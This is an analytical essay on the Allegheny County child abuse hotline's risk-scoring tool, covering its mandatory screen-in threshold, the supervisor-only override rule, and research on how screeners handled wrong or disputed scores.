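# Risk Scores That Only a Supervisor Can Override: Mandatory Thresholds and Frontline Judgement

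## How a score becomes a default, and what an override costs

Screeners at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, take calls, look through county records and run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), software that scores most reports from 1 to 20. A score of 18 or above leads to an investigation unless a supervisor decides against it, so a screener who thinks the family doesn't need one can't close the report herself. Screeners can have good reasons to doubt a score. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a high score that seemed to come mainly from the record of a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The staff set that score aside, but the screener could only recommend doing so. Screeners also met families whose scores they believed were high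 because two parents in a dispute kept reporting each other.

Courts, hospitals, insurers and welfare agencies use decision support tools, software that gives a score, warning or recommendation to the person making a decision. Many leave that person free to ignore the output. Some agencies attach a consequence to a high score, which takes effect unless someone with authority stops it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes an old tension in frontline public service between treating like cases alike, which calls for rules, and responding to the particular person, which calls for discretion. An automatic consequence that can be overridden is an attempt to provide some of each. Whether it works depends a good deal on how burdensome an override is for the person who wants one.

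### Scores, thresholds and defaults

A risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, usually from past records. In Allegheny, the outcome is a judge ordering the child's removal from home within two years of the report. The score alone does not require any action. Under a mandatory threshold, or trigger, a score at or above a set level leads to a specified action unless someone with authority stops it. Reports that reach the threshold are flagged. In Allegheny, the action is to "screen in" the report, which means sending it for investigation. To "screen out" a report is to close it without investigation.

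"Mandatory" is too strong a word for the flag. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the flag makes screening in the default, the outcome that stands if nobody changes it, but does not oblige anybody to screen in. The hotline's software later began filling in that choice in advance, as the Department (2024) explains, and supervisors regularly change it.

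An override is any decision that departs from the tool's score, recommendation or default. It is corrective if the tool was wrong in that case. An override need not be corrective, because a worker may accept the score as an estimate of risk and still have reason to depart from it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that risk is only one factor in a screening decision, alongside the agency's resources, any recent investigation of the family and what the caller said.

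People who work with such tools can make two opposite mistakes. One is automation bias, which is relying on a tool's recommendation, or its lack of a warning, despite available information that shows the tool is wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, divides this bias into two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, a screener might send an investigator to a family because the score was 19, giving no weight to the fact that the father was in jail. An error of omission is failing to act because the tool gave no warning. In one of Skitka's flight simulations, students with an automated monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to report, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18.

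Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and ran five studies. In the first, participants used application files to forecast how well business school students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts next to the true results. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more forecasts would depend on their own predictions or the model's. Across the studies, the model forecast more accurately than people did, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues attributed this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

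Hotline screeners could plausibly show either automation bias or algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnostic work, such as reading cockpit instruments, where someone could in principle know the right answer at the time. Evidence of algorithm aversion comes mostly from forecasts of what people will do. A screener has to make both kinds of judgement, deciding whether a child is in danger today and what may happen over the next two years.

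### Four features of an override rule

Rules about overrides differ in who may depart from the tool, in which direction, at what price, and in what record the agency keeps.

Under a supervisor-only override, the frontline worker can propose a departure but only a supervisor can authorise it. Allegheny's rule is close to this, but accounts differ on who makes the screening decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) responds to the worry that caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score" by saying that supervisors make all the screening decisions, flagged or not, and have full discretion. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead describe a call worker who decides, and who needs a supervisor's approval only to close a flagged report. If a supervisor decides every report anyway, the flag adds a procedure for someone who would already have read the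 file, rather than bringing in a second reviewer. Kawakami and colleagues, who observed the work, support the county's description: the screener recommends, the supervisor decides, and a supervisor who wants to close a report scored 18 or higher has to go through an override process.

The original Allegheny trigger worked in only one direction. Closing a high-scoring report required an override, but sending an investigator to a low-scoring family did not. A one-way rule protects against a screener who dismisses a real warning, but it does not help a child whose danger is missing from the records. Kawakami and colleagues describe such a case, in which staff investigated despite a low score because they were worried about a relative who was visiting the child. By 2024 the county had also added a default towards closing some low-scoring reports on older children.

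A worker who overrides a score may need approval, have to give a written reason, face a delay or be reprimanded. Getting approval means taking time to persuade someone else, who may refuse. A written reason may take only minutes, but it leaves the worker's name on a judgement that could look terrible a year later. Workers can also be discouraged in ways that no rule mentions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that some screeners felt pressure to follow the AFST, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a text on the law and economics of data, treats burdens of this kind as a defect. One of its principles of oversight is that overriding should not harm the careers of staff whom managers judge by the volume of work they get through. Supervisor-only rules are based on the opposite idea,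 that it is good for overrides to be somewhat difficult.

The county said in 2019 that it documents and reviews overrides. An agency can log only the final decision, or it can also log the worker's own view, her override request, the supervisor's answer and the reasons. Only the fuller log includes requests that a supervisor refused. Even that log misses cases where a worker disagreed with the score but didn't request an override, unless the agency asks for her opinion before she sees the score.

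### A worked example of the two-step gate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a tool flags 200 families for investigation, but only 100 need one. A screener spots 60 of the 100 wrong flags, but she also mistakenly wants to close 20 of the 100 reports that deserve an investigation. She needs a supervisor's approval to close any of them. She asks for it 80% of the time, and the supervisor approves 75% of her sound requests and 25% of her mistaken ones.

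| | 100 wrongly flagged families | 100 rightly flagged families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screener wants to close the report | 60 | 20 |
| She refers it upward | 48 | 16 |
| Supervisor agrees to close it | 36 | 4 |

If the screener could close reports alone, she would spare 60 families a needless investigation and miss 20 cases. With the gate, 36 families are spared and 4 cases are missed. The gate adds 24 needless investigations and prevents 16 missed cases, so it is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than 1.5 times (24/16) as bad as a needless investigation.

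That break-even figure depends on how many of the tool's flags are wrong. If there are 300 wrong flags for the same 100 right ones, the screener spots 180 of the wrong ones, and 108 of those overrides get through the gate. The gate then causes 72 extra needless investigations against the same 16 missed cases, so the break-even figure is 4.5. With these staff, it is always 1.5 times the number of wrong flags per right one. An agency that lowers its threshold and flags more families who need nothing therefore makes its gate harder to justify, even if everyone at the hotline behaves exactly as before.

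The gate's value also depends heavily on how well the supervisor can tell a sound request from a mistaken one. If the supervisor of the 200 families' cases signs every request, the gate prevents 12 corrections and 4 missed cases, so it breaks even when a missed case is 3 times as bad as a needless investigation. If the supervisor instead approves half of all requests at random, the gate prevents 36 corrections and 12 missed cases. The break-even figure is still 3, because it is the ratio of the screener's good closures to her bad ones, 60 to 20. A gate that doesn't separate good requests from bad beats free discretion only where her overrides, taken as a whole, do more harm than good, and then the agency would do better to forbid them. With the discerning supervisor in the table, the gate beats free discretion once a missed case is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless investigation, and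 it beats a ban on overrides until a missed case is more than 9 times as bad (36 corrections against 4 missed cases).

Nobody can look up the true ratio of harms at a child abuse hotline. The county chose its threshold to catch as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury, and someone thinking of those children will put the ratio far above 9. But a "missed case" in the example is any family that should have been investigated, and presumably few of those cases end in a death. Closing a report is also often not final. In the county's historical data, nine in ten of the highest-scoring children whose reports it had closed were reported to the hotline again within two years. As for the harm of a needless investigation, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that an investigation burdens the family and that the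 agency cannot investigate every call, so a needless visit may also take an investigator away from a child who needs one.

In the same historical data, half of the highest-scoring children whom the county investigated entered foster care within two years. If a flag counts as right when the child enters foster care, that is roughly one wrong flag for each right one, as in the table. This test is crude because a family can need help without losing a child.

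### Does the price remove bad overrides or good ones?

The example assumes that the effort of asking a supervisor for an override deters the screener from sound requests as much as from mistaken ones. Disagreements about supervisor-only rules are mostly about this assumption.

On one view, making a worker explain an override filters out weak ones, because she will drop a vague hunch but persist when she knows something definite, such as where the father is. Evidence supports the premise that many overrides need filtering. Green reviewed research on the central assumption of 41 government policies, that people can oversee algorithms. He concludes that people are generally bad at judging when to depart from an algorithm, and that judges in several American jurisdictions have typically overridden risk scores for the worse. He counts the Allegheny hotline as a partial exception. However, he does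 not recommend making overrides harder for workers. He argues that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a tool, because otherwise a human signature makes a bad tool look respectable.

On the other view the price suppresses correct overrides, because what the worker knows and the tool does not is exactly what gets lost when she goes along with it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give this argument a mathematical form. In hotline terms, let N be the harm of a needless investigation and M the harm of a missed case. A screener who cares only about those harms should close a report when she puts the chance that the child is in danger at or below

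N / (N + M).

Now suppose she suffers an extra personal loss, D, if she closes a report against a flag and turns out to be wrong. It might be an audit, or blame, or simply the sting of having gone against the machine. Her cut-off falls to

N / (N + M + D).

If M is four times N, she closes reports with up to a 20% chance of danger when there is no penalty. A D of five times N lowers that limit to 10% for flagged reports, so every flagged family between 10% and 20% gets an investigation that she considers a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never improves the decisions in their model and can make them worse. In some settings, giving a recommendation does more harm than giving none. It follows, under some regularity conditions, that the larger the penalty for overruling a flag, the more sparingly the designer should issue flags. They also suggest that the tool give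 no recommendation in the cases where it is least certain.

This result is strong, but it partly reflects the model's assumptions. The decision-maker weighs the evidence correctly and, apart from wanting to avoid the penalty, shares the agency's goals. The main model therefore has no careless overrides for the penalty to deter. The dispute is over whether real screeners resemble this decision-maker.

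The penalty D applies only to mistaken overrides, so a screener who is certain can ignore it, whereas every override involves paperwork and waiting. If a screener minds that effort as much as the harm of a needless investigation, she will never request an override, however sure she is. By this reasoning, a long form is a worse way to prevent bad overrides than occasionally asking hard questions about one that went wrong.

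With the hypothetical numbers, the two views can lead to very different results. Suppose the supervisor approves every request, so that only the screener's reluctance to ask matters. If she still refers 54 of her 60 sound requests but only 10 of her 20 mistaken ones, the gate prevents 6 sound overrides and 10 missed cases, and it is worth having even if a missed case is somewhat less bad than a needless investigation. If she refers 30 of the sound requests and 16 of the mistaken ones, the gate prevents 30 sound overrides and only 4 missed cases, so a missed case would have to be at least 7.5 times as bad as a needless investigation to justify it. Workers also differ from one another. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges override often and that a subset of them outperform the algorithm. Making overrides equally hard for everyone hinders those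 judges as much as their colleagues.

### Why the override rate is ambiguous

An override rate is not reliable evidence of whether humans remain in charge, although agencies often cite theirs to show that they do and critics cite low rates to show that they do not. Two hypothetical agencies could each flag 200 families and override 10 of the flags, a rate of 5%. At the first, only 10 flags were wrong, and staff overrode them all. At the second, 100 were wrong, and staff overrode 10 and sent investigators to the other 90 families. The same rate can therefore result from an excellent tool or a deferential workforce.

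High override rates are also hard to interpret. From December 2016 to November 2018, Allegheny screened in 61% of the reports that carried the mandatory flag, so supervisors closed roughly four in ten. Staff clearly didn't follow the flag every time, but that could mean either that the tool was mediocre and they noticed its errors, or that it was good and they distrusted it. Requiring a supervisor's approval makes the rate even harder to interpret because it hides some of the screeners' disagreement. In the worked example, the screener disagreed with 80 of the 200 flags (40%), but the agency's files would show only 40 overrides (20%) and no record of the 16 disagreements she kept to herself.

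*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against treating a high correction rate as proof of good oversight. It recommends that auditors also examine the reasons for rejecting a tool's output, the time reviewers spend, and a selection of individual cases. For the two agencies with the 5% rate, the most useful cases to examine would be the ones nobody overrode, because they include the 90 needless investigations.

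An auditor has to know which flags were wrong, and at a hotline this is hard to establish afterwards. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) observes that the decision to investigate can change the outcome the tool predicts. If a child stays with the family after an investigation, the child may never have been in danger, or the visit may have brought help in time. When a supervisor closes a flagged report, nobody investigates, and the agency may learn of a mistake only if somebody calls again.

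## Allegheny County's child abuse hotline: how the mandatory trigger works

Pennsylvania law sorts reports of child maltreatment into two kinds. Allegheny County must investigate every allegation of abuse or severe neglect, whatever the score. It can choose whether to investigate the rest, known as general protective services reports, which include neglect, truancy and parents' substance use, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). The hotline's flag matters only for these reports, which made up 11,751 of the 15,768 it received in 2017.

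### From the call to the supervisor's decision

Suppose a teacher calls about a nine-year-old who often arrives at school hungry. The screener notes what the teacher has seen and who lives with the child. She then searches the county's child welfare files, court and jail databases, and a data warehouse that links records from many public services. She uses all this to rate the risk to the child and the severity of any immediate threat to the child's safety, each from 1 to 3. She runs the AFST, which takes one click, only after she has made both ratings.

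The software locks the screener's ratings once the screener has seen the score. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation by Hornby Zeller Associates that the county commissioned, reports that a staff member suggested removing this lock. The lock is inconvenient, but it preserves the screener's opinion from before the score could sway it.

The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and the supervisor decides. Staff who want more information first can order a field screen, which is a visit to the family before that decision. The county requires one for some reports, such as those involving children aged three or younger. If the supervisor screens the report in, an investigator takes over. A high score can lead to an investigation, but the investigator doesn't see the score and so can't use it to reach a conclusion.

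Before August 2016, screeners gathered information and supervisors decided. According to Hornby Zeller Associates, when the county introduced the AFST, it began asking screeners for a recommendation on reports without the mandatory flag, and the supervisor would approve or change that recommendation. Screeners therefore gained a formal say in ordinary cases when the flag limited their say in the highest-scoring ones.

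The trigger can only take effect once somebody runs the tool. In late 2017 the hotline was busy and short-staffed, and screeners began sorting calls into piles by how serious they sounded. Some reports in the "likely not serious" pile turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services admits that it was lucky to notice, since it had no monitoring and frontline managers had not reported the problem. It now tracks how long each report waits for a score. The trigger also can't apply when the county has too little information to score a report. As of April 2017, about 10% of reports got no score because the county held only basic details, such as age and address, on the people involved.

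### What the score predicts

Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues built the first version to predict court-ordered removals (*Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2017). Deaths and near-fatal injuries from maltreatment would have been a more objective target, but they were too rare to model. In almost five years of data, only 21 children died or suffered a near-fatal injury from maltreatment more than 50 days after a call about them. Removals were far more common and still indicated serious concern.

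To build the model, the developers took 76,964 records from April 2010 to April 2014, each covering one child in one report. For each record they reconstructed what the county knew on the day of the call about everyone involved, including earlier reports, jail bookings, juvenile probation, welfare benefits and mental health treatment. This gave them more than 800 possible predictors. They discarded those with little statistical weight, repeated the test on 50 random samples, and kept 112, then used regression to assign each one a weight.

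The software turns the resulting probability into a rank. A score of 20 means the child falls in the riskiest 5% of records, 19 means the next 5%, and so on. A child who scores 20 is therefore more likely to be removed than almost anyone else reported to the hotline, but removal may still be unlikely in absolute terms.

The usual measure of such a model is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not. Random ranking would score 50%. The developers first reported about 76% for Version 1, but their test was too easy because some siblings appeared in both the training and test data. The county later corrected the figure to 70%. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) reports 76% for Version 2.

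Removal is an awkward outcome to predict because it depends on what officials do as well as on what happens to the child. The county's defence is that a judge decides on removal after hearing lawyers for all sides. The developers accept that a model like theirs may still be predicting the system's response to a family, so they checked the scores against hospital records. The odds of a later hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children in high-risk reports as for other children, and the odds of a visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high. As a placebo test they used cancer, which maltreatment should not cause, and found no strong link. That holds for children overall, but among non-Black children the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 (95% interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly above the 1.60 for abusive injury in the same group. Some of the link between scores and hospital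 visits may therefore be unrelated to maltreatment.

### Why the highest-scoring child counts

Every child named in a report gets a score, and staff see only the highest. Frontline staff had told the developers that the label "victim" in the county's files was somewhat arbitrary, and that they had to assess every child in the report anyway. Showing the highest score also prevents a sibling's low score from weakening a warning about one child.

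The maximum rule also makes large families more likely to reach the threshold. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of children's records. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a report naming three children would have a 1 − 0.85³ = 39% chance of including at least one such score. The real effect is smaller because siblings share much of their family history. When the 2017 developers applied the threshold to past reports, it flagged 24% of them, and the maximum rule presumably explains why that share is higher than 15%.

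Children were removed from their homes within two years in 22% of the reports that Version 1 would have flagged, compared with 2% of those in its low category. The county had investigated 75% of the flagged group and closed the rest without investigation. Even if every removal followed an investigation, the rate among the investigated reports would be only about 30%. The county's figure of one half for its highest-scoring children, used in the previous section's worked example, presumably describes a narrower group near the top of the scale. If a flag counts as right only when a removal follows, the threshold produces about 3.5 wrong flags for each right one. With the staff in that example, requiring a supervisor to approve overrides would then be worthwhile only if a missed case were at least about five times as bad as a needless investigation.

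### How the rule has changed

| | Default is to investigate | Default is to close | What the screener sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1, August 2016 to November 2018 | A child's removal score is 18 or higher | No such rule | The score, with a "mandatory screen-in" alert if flagged |
| Version 2, as of April 2019 | Highest score is 18 or higher and a child is under 16 | Highest score is 10 or lower and every child is at least 12 | A protocol label if either rule applies, otherwise the score |
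| April 2024 | Highest score is 18 or higher and a child is under 16 | Highest score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7 | A protocol label if either rule applies, otherwise the score |

Version 1 also had a second model, which predicted whether somebody would report the child again if the county closed the case. The screen displayed the higher of the two scores, but only the removal score could trigger the flag, so a family could have a displayed score of 20 without being a mandatory screen-in. The developers dropped the second model in Version 2, partly because custody disputes with frequent calls could produce high scores, and partly because staff did not think many of its high-scoring cases were ones to investigate.

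Version 1 also ignored the nature of the allegation. The score was meant to capture long-term risk from a family's history, leaving staff to judge the current complaint. A family with a heavy record could reach the threshold whatever the caller had described, and only a supervisor could then give the call itself any weight, by lifting the flag. Screeners asked the county to include the allegation in the model. The county did so in Version 2 and said that this increased screeners' confidence in the score.

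Version 2 renamed the mandatory screen-in the "high-risk protocol" and added a "low-risk protocol". The developers estimated that the high-risk protocol would cover 24% of reports and the low-risk protocol 4%. They give the age limit for the high-risk protocol as "16 years or younger" in the definition but "Under Age 16" in the on-screen message. The county uses under 16 in its other accounts.

In both protocols, a label replaced the number. That may stop a screener from treating a score of 20 as a final decision, but it also hides whether a report only just reached the threshold, which is useful when deciding whether to argue for an override.

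The Allegheny County Department of Human Services was still using the tool at the end of October 2026. Its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described staff using the score alongside their experience and expertise. The April 2024 rules may still apply, but the page doesn't mention thresholds or protocols. It also describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, which is looser than what the model predicts.

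### Why the county wanted a trigger

Before the AFST, screeners could already look up most of the records that the model uses. According to the 2017 developers, screeners had difficulty reading them all in time and weighing them consistently. A father's recent arrest might lead to an investigation in one case and go unnoticed in the next. When the developers applied the model to past reports, they found that the county had closed a quarter of those above the threshold and investigated 24% of those in the low category. (Elsewhere, the county says it investigated 48% of "lowest-risk" cases, but doesn't define the group.) A purely advisory tool might have left many of these decisions unchanged.

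The county set the threshold with fatal and near-fatal injuries in mind. In the developers' test, it would have flagged 60 of 123 reports involving children with such an injury, or 49%. It flagged 24% of all reports, so it caught about twice as many of these cases as a random selection of the same size would have. Most of those injuries had happened before the report or around the same time, and only 18 came more than 50 days after it. The developers say they used the cases as a marker of high-risk families, not as deaths that the tool would have prevented.

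The county and the tool's developers described the strength of the rule differently in 2017. The developers wrote that the county would require screeners to accept reports above the threshold unless a supervisor overrode the requirement. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) states that the score "should never override the workers' clinical judgment" about whether to investigate. The two statements are consistent only if "workers" means supervisors, because screeners could not override the requirement themselves.

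By 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services was calling the defaults "nudges" and said it had chosen them because it worried the score would have too much power over decisions. On this account, the supervisor's override was meant to restrain the tool. But the county also said that the nudges had only minimally increased agreement with the model, and that it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. It seems to have wanted staff to be able to override the rule but usually follow it.

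### What reviewers and staff worried about

The main ethical review was favourable. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) argue for judging a predictive tool against the alternative, because screeners made errors before the AFST and would go on making them without it. False alarms alone therefore don't settle whether to use the tool. Dare and Gambrill hold that predictive models make fewer errors than checklists or experienced professionals, and have error rates that are easier to see. Their support comes with conditions, including training against confirmation bias, continued monitoring, adequate funding, and room for professionals to exercise judgement about families the tool identifies as high-risk.

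Dare and Gambrill think a mandatory trigger does not violate the last condition, though it might seem to. They mention mandated home visits as one possible response to a high score, and regard such a visit as the opportunity for judgement that they want, because a professional will meet the family and find out whether the tool was right. This argument works if an investigation is mainly a way of gathering information, but it is weaker if the investigation itself does harm. The tool's developers acknowledge that investigations can harm families, and say that society should want as few as possible, other things being equal.

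The county called Dare and Gambrill an independent team, but Vaithianathan and colleagues list both reviewers as members of the consortium that won the contract for the project. This doesn't refute Dare and Gambrill's argument.

Veale (2019), in *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, reviews another of the county's schemes, which would offer voluntary help to families with newborns, and discusses the AFST as a precedent. He accepts that an agency may rightly discourage disagreement where there is strong evidence for doing so, and notes that the AFST did this by allowing screeners to disagree only by appealing to the supervisor on duty. Supervisors still lifted many flags, which he takes as a strong sign of critical independence. He worries that overrides may become rarer as staff who remember working without the tool leave, and that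 new screeners may never learn to assess a report unaided. He recommends that the county follow up disagreements without seeming to blame the people who disagreed.

Staff had more practical doubts. Before the launch, one administrator told Hornby Zeller Associates that the rule might force an investigation even when the caller had described nothing that warranted one. In early 2017, 18 of the 21 screeners answered a survey. Thirteen said they occasionally saw scores that seemed inaccurate, and two more said they saw them a moderate amount of the time. Nine were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. Some objected to mandatory flags on families who already had an open case, and one said that these families always scored high or mandatory. If that was right, some of the flags went to families whom a caseworker was already visiting.

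The word "risk" also caused misunderstanding, because screeners were used to it meaning imminent danger of serious harm, whereas the AFST predicts events over two years. A screener's judgement of a family's "risk" could therefore differ from the AFST score while both were correct.

### How often supervisors lift the flag

The county has published several figures that look inconsistent. Some of them measure different things.

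| Reports | Period | Share investigated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those that Version 1 would have flagged, had it existed | April 2010 to April 2014 | 75% |
| Flagged | The tool's first full year | 63% |
| Flagged | December 2016 to November 2018 | 61% |
| Flagged, according to a 2018 study that the county cites | Not given | About 75% |

The 63% and 61% figures both count reports, and they agree well enough, since the shorter period falls largely or wholly within the longer one. The county has also said that supervisors screened out more than a third of the *children* whom Version 1 classed as highest risk, which is consistent with both figures.

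The last row is harder to explain. In its April 2024 summary of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites Chouldechova and colleagues' 2018 study as finding that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory flags. A 2018 study can only cover the tool's early life, but the county's own override rate for the first full year is 37%. The study may have covered only the first months, or counted children rather than reports. A glitch in the first year also displayed some wrong scores, so the rate depends on whether one counts the flags that staff saw or the flags that correct scores would have produced. The county doesn't say in its summary which of these applies. The better figure to quote is the 39% override rate from the complete count for December 2016 to November 2018.

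The 25% of reports closed in the first row of the table are separate from that disputed quarter. They were not overrides, because the county had no trigger yet and so no flag to lift. In the table, the county investigated these high-scoring families more often before it had a trigger (75%) than afterwards (61%), but the comparison is unreliable. The developers calculated the earlier scores after the fact from complete records, the county changed its rules on home visits when it launched the tool, and the overall share of reports it investigated fell from 47% to 41%.

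Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince of Stanford University made a better comparison in an evaluation that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarised in 2023. After adjusting for differences between families, they found that the county had become substantially more likely to investigate high-risk children and less likely to investigate low-risk ones. They measured the tool together with the policies around it, not the trigger alone. The trigger's own effect is best seen at the boundary between scores of 17 and 18, where the families are similar but the default changes. Veale notes an observable drop in closures there, so the rule appears to have some effect, even if the county found that effect disappointing.

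During Version 1 the county investigated 47% of the reports in the category just below mandatory, 42% of medium ones and 31% of low ones. Among the reports it investigated, it opened a case for services in 45% of the flagged ones and 35% of the low-scoring ones. The investigators did not know the scores, so the ten-point gap is some evidence that flagged families had greater need. The gap is modest, perhaps because staff investigated a low-scoring family only when the call itself was alarming.

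Supervisors routinely overrode the flag, doing so in 39% of cases. If 24% of the 11,751 eligible reports in 2017 were flagged, supervisors handled roughly 2,800 flagged reports and closed about 1,100 of them, or about three a day.

The county explains that many of the flagged children were older, and that screening staff did not feel the allegations about them amounted to abuse or neglect. These children had long histories with child protection, and hospital data confirmed that they faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. By this account, the model often identified real danger, but supervisors were often right that an investigation was the wrong response. The county concluded that it should find a way to direct these teenagers to other help. The mandatory trigger cannot do that because it is tied to a single action, and the age limit of 16 in Version 2 removed only some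 of these cases.

### Thresholds as policy choices

Gerchick and colleagues argue in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) that the AFST's thresholds and protocols are policy choices presented as technical ones. The county's documents offer considerable support for this argument. The aim of catching as many of the gravest cases as possible cannot fully explain a threshold of 18, because a threshold of 17 would catch at least as many, and a threshold of 1 would catch every child with a score. Somebody decided how many extra investigations were justified to catch each additional child. The developers published the figures relevant to this decision, but neither they nor the county stated that number.

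The county has not denied that people chose the rules. In 2019 Vaithianathan and colleagues described the new protocols under the heading "Policy", separately from the modelling. In its 2024 summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that leadership drove changes to the policies over time, and that these changes also reflect input from frontline staff and data analysis. The summary does not cite Gerchick and colleagues' paper and is not a direct reply to it. It is a reasonable answer to the charge of passing policy off as statistics, but it does not explain why the county chose these particular numbers.

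The county can extend the low-risk protocol to more children without altering the model. Between 2019 and 2024 it raised the protocol's maximum score from 10 to 12 and lowered the minimum age from 12 to 7. If the scores still divide children into twenty equal groups, the share of children whose scores count as low grew from 50% to 60%. Under the 2019 rule, staff would have had full discretion over the teacher's call about the hungry nine-year-old. Under the 2024 rule, if the child has no younger siblings and the family scores 12 or less, the software fills in "screen out", and a supervisor has to override it before anyone investigates.

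## What Allegheny's hotline workers did with wrong and disputed scores

For at least its first 17 months, the AFST often displayed the wrong score. The software queried the county's databases while a screener worked on a report, and some of those queries wrongly returned zero, so a mother with three earlier reports on file could count as having none. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could open the same files and see the correct entries.

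The county disclosed the problem, and De-Arteaga and colleagues used it as a natural experiment, an accident that changes people's circumstances much as a researcher might on purpose. The glitch had, in effect, given hotline staff false scores for real children, which no researcher could ethically do. The researchers could later recalculate each score from the right inputs. Staff who simply followed the screen would have treated all reports showing the same score alike, so the researchers could check whether staff treated those with a wrong score differently.

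### What the glitch changed

Most of the wrong scores were too low, because a missing record usually makes a family look safer. In a 2022 reanalysis of 10,946 reports on which staff had discretion, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the displayed score was too low in 53%, correct in 22% and too high in 24%. The errors were often small, but even a small error can move a family across the threshold of 18, and many mandatory flags did not appear.

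| | Flag on the screen | No flag on the screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct inputs would have produced a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct inputs would not have produced a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The software failed to display 69% of the flags it should have, so the supervisor-only rule never took effect for most of the highest-scoring families. Only 9% of these reports carried a flag, although the developers had expected the threshold to flag about 24%. The estimate of three lifted flags a day is based on the developers' figure, so it is too high for this period. Supervisors lifted roughly a third of the 932 flags in 17 months, or fewer than one a day.

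The families whose scores the glitch made too low tended to be those with something on file, because a query that wrongly returns zero makes no difference to a family whose true count is zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether the errors were random by trying to predict the size of each one from the other data on the case, and their predictions were much better than guesses. Two families with the same displayed score could therefore differ in ways that a screener would notice despite the error.

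This limits what the staff's decisions can prove. If staff treated wrong scores differently from right ones, they were not blindly following the screen. But if they investigated more families whose scores were too high, the cause might be automation bias, or staff might have had other reasons to worry about those families. So the researchers also looked at what happened after the investigation.

In the glitch studies, a "correct" score is only the score the model produces from accurate inputs. If an accurate record of the absent father in jail puts his child's family at 19, the 19 counts as correct, and a supervisor who sensibly lifts the flag gets no credit for it. The studies therefore test whether staff notice faulty inputs, but provide little evidence of how well staff notice when the model misjudges a family from accurate inputs.

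### Warnings that never appeared

Staff responded well to scores that were too low. The 2020 paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues covers 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators, who did not see the scores, then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second. Staff also investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores.

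Among families who should have had a flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more demanding method, comparing reports with the same correct score while allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it was right. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Among the families whom staff investigated, the odds that investigators offered services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high when the displayed score had been too low. So the investigated families with scores that were too low were probably at higher risk than their correct scores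 implied, which may have made them easier to spot. Either way, low displayed scores did not stop staff from acting, and the researchers conclude that staff avoided errors of omission.

Much of the increase in investigations of the highest-scoring reports may have come from the score itself, or from a change in staff habits, and relatively little from having to ask a supervisor. In the 2022 analysis, staff investigated 65% of these reports before the tool and 77% afterwards, though most of the flags never appeared. After the launch, the rate was about the same with a flag on the screen as without one. The researchers call this perhaps surprising, but point out that most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

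(The two papers give different base rates. The 2020 paper has staff investigating about 45% of all reports after the launch, and the 2022 paper 57%. The patterns agree, but percentages from one paper should not be set against percentages from the other.)

### Forty-one false flags

Workers had more difficulty correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, because they needed an override to close a wrongly flagged report but not to investigate a low-scoring family.

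In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that staff investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory flag on the screen, but only 57% of those where the flag was false. They took this as a sign that staff were catching errors even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

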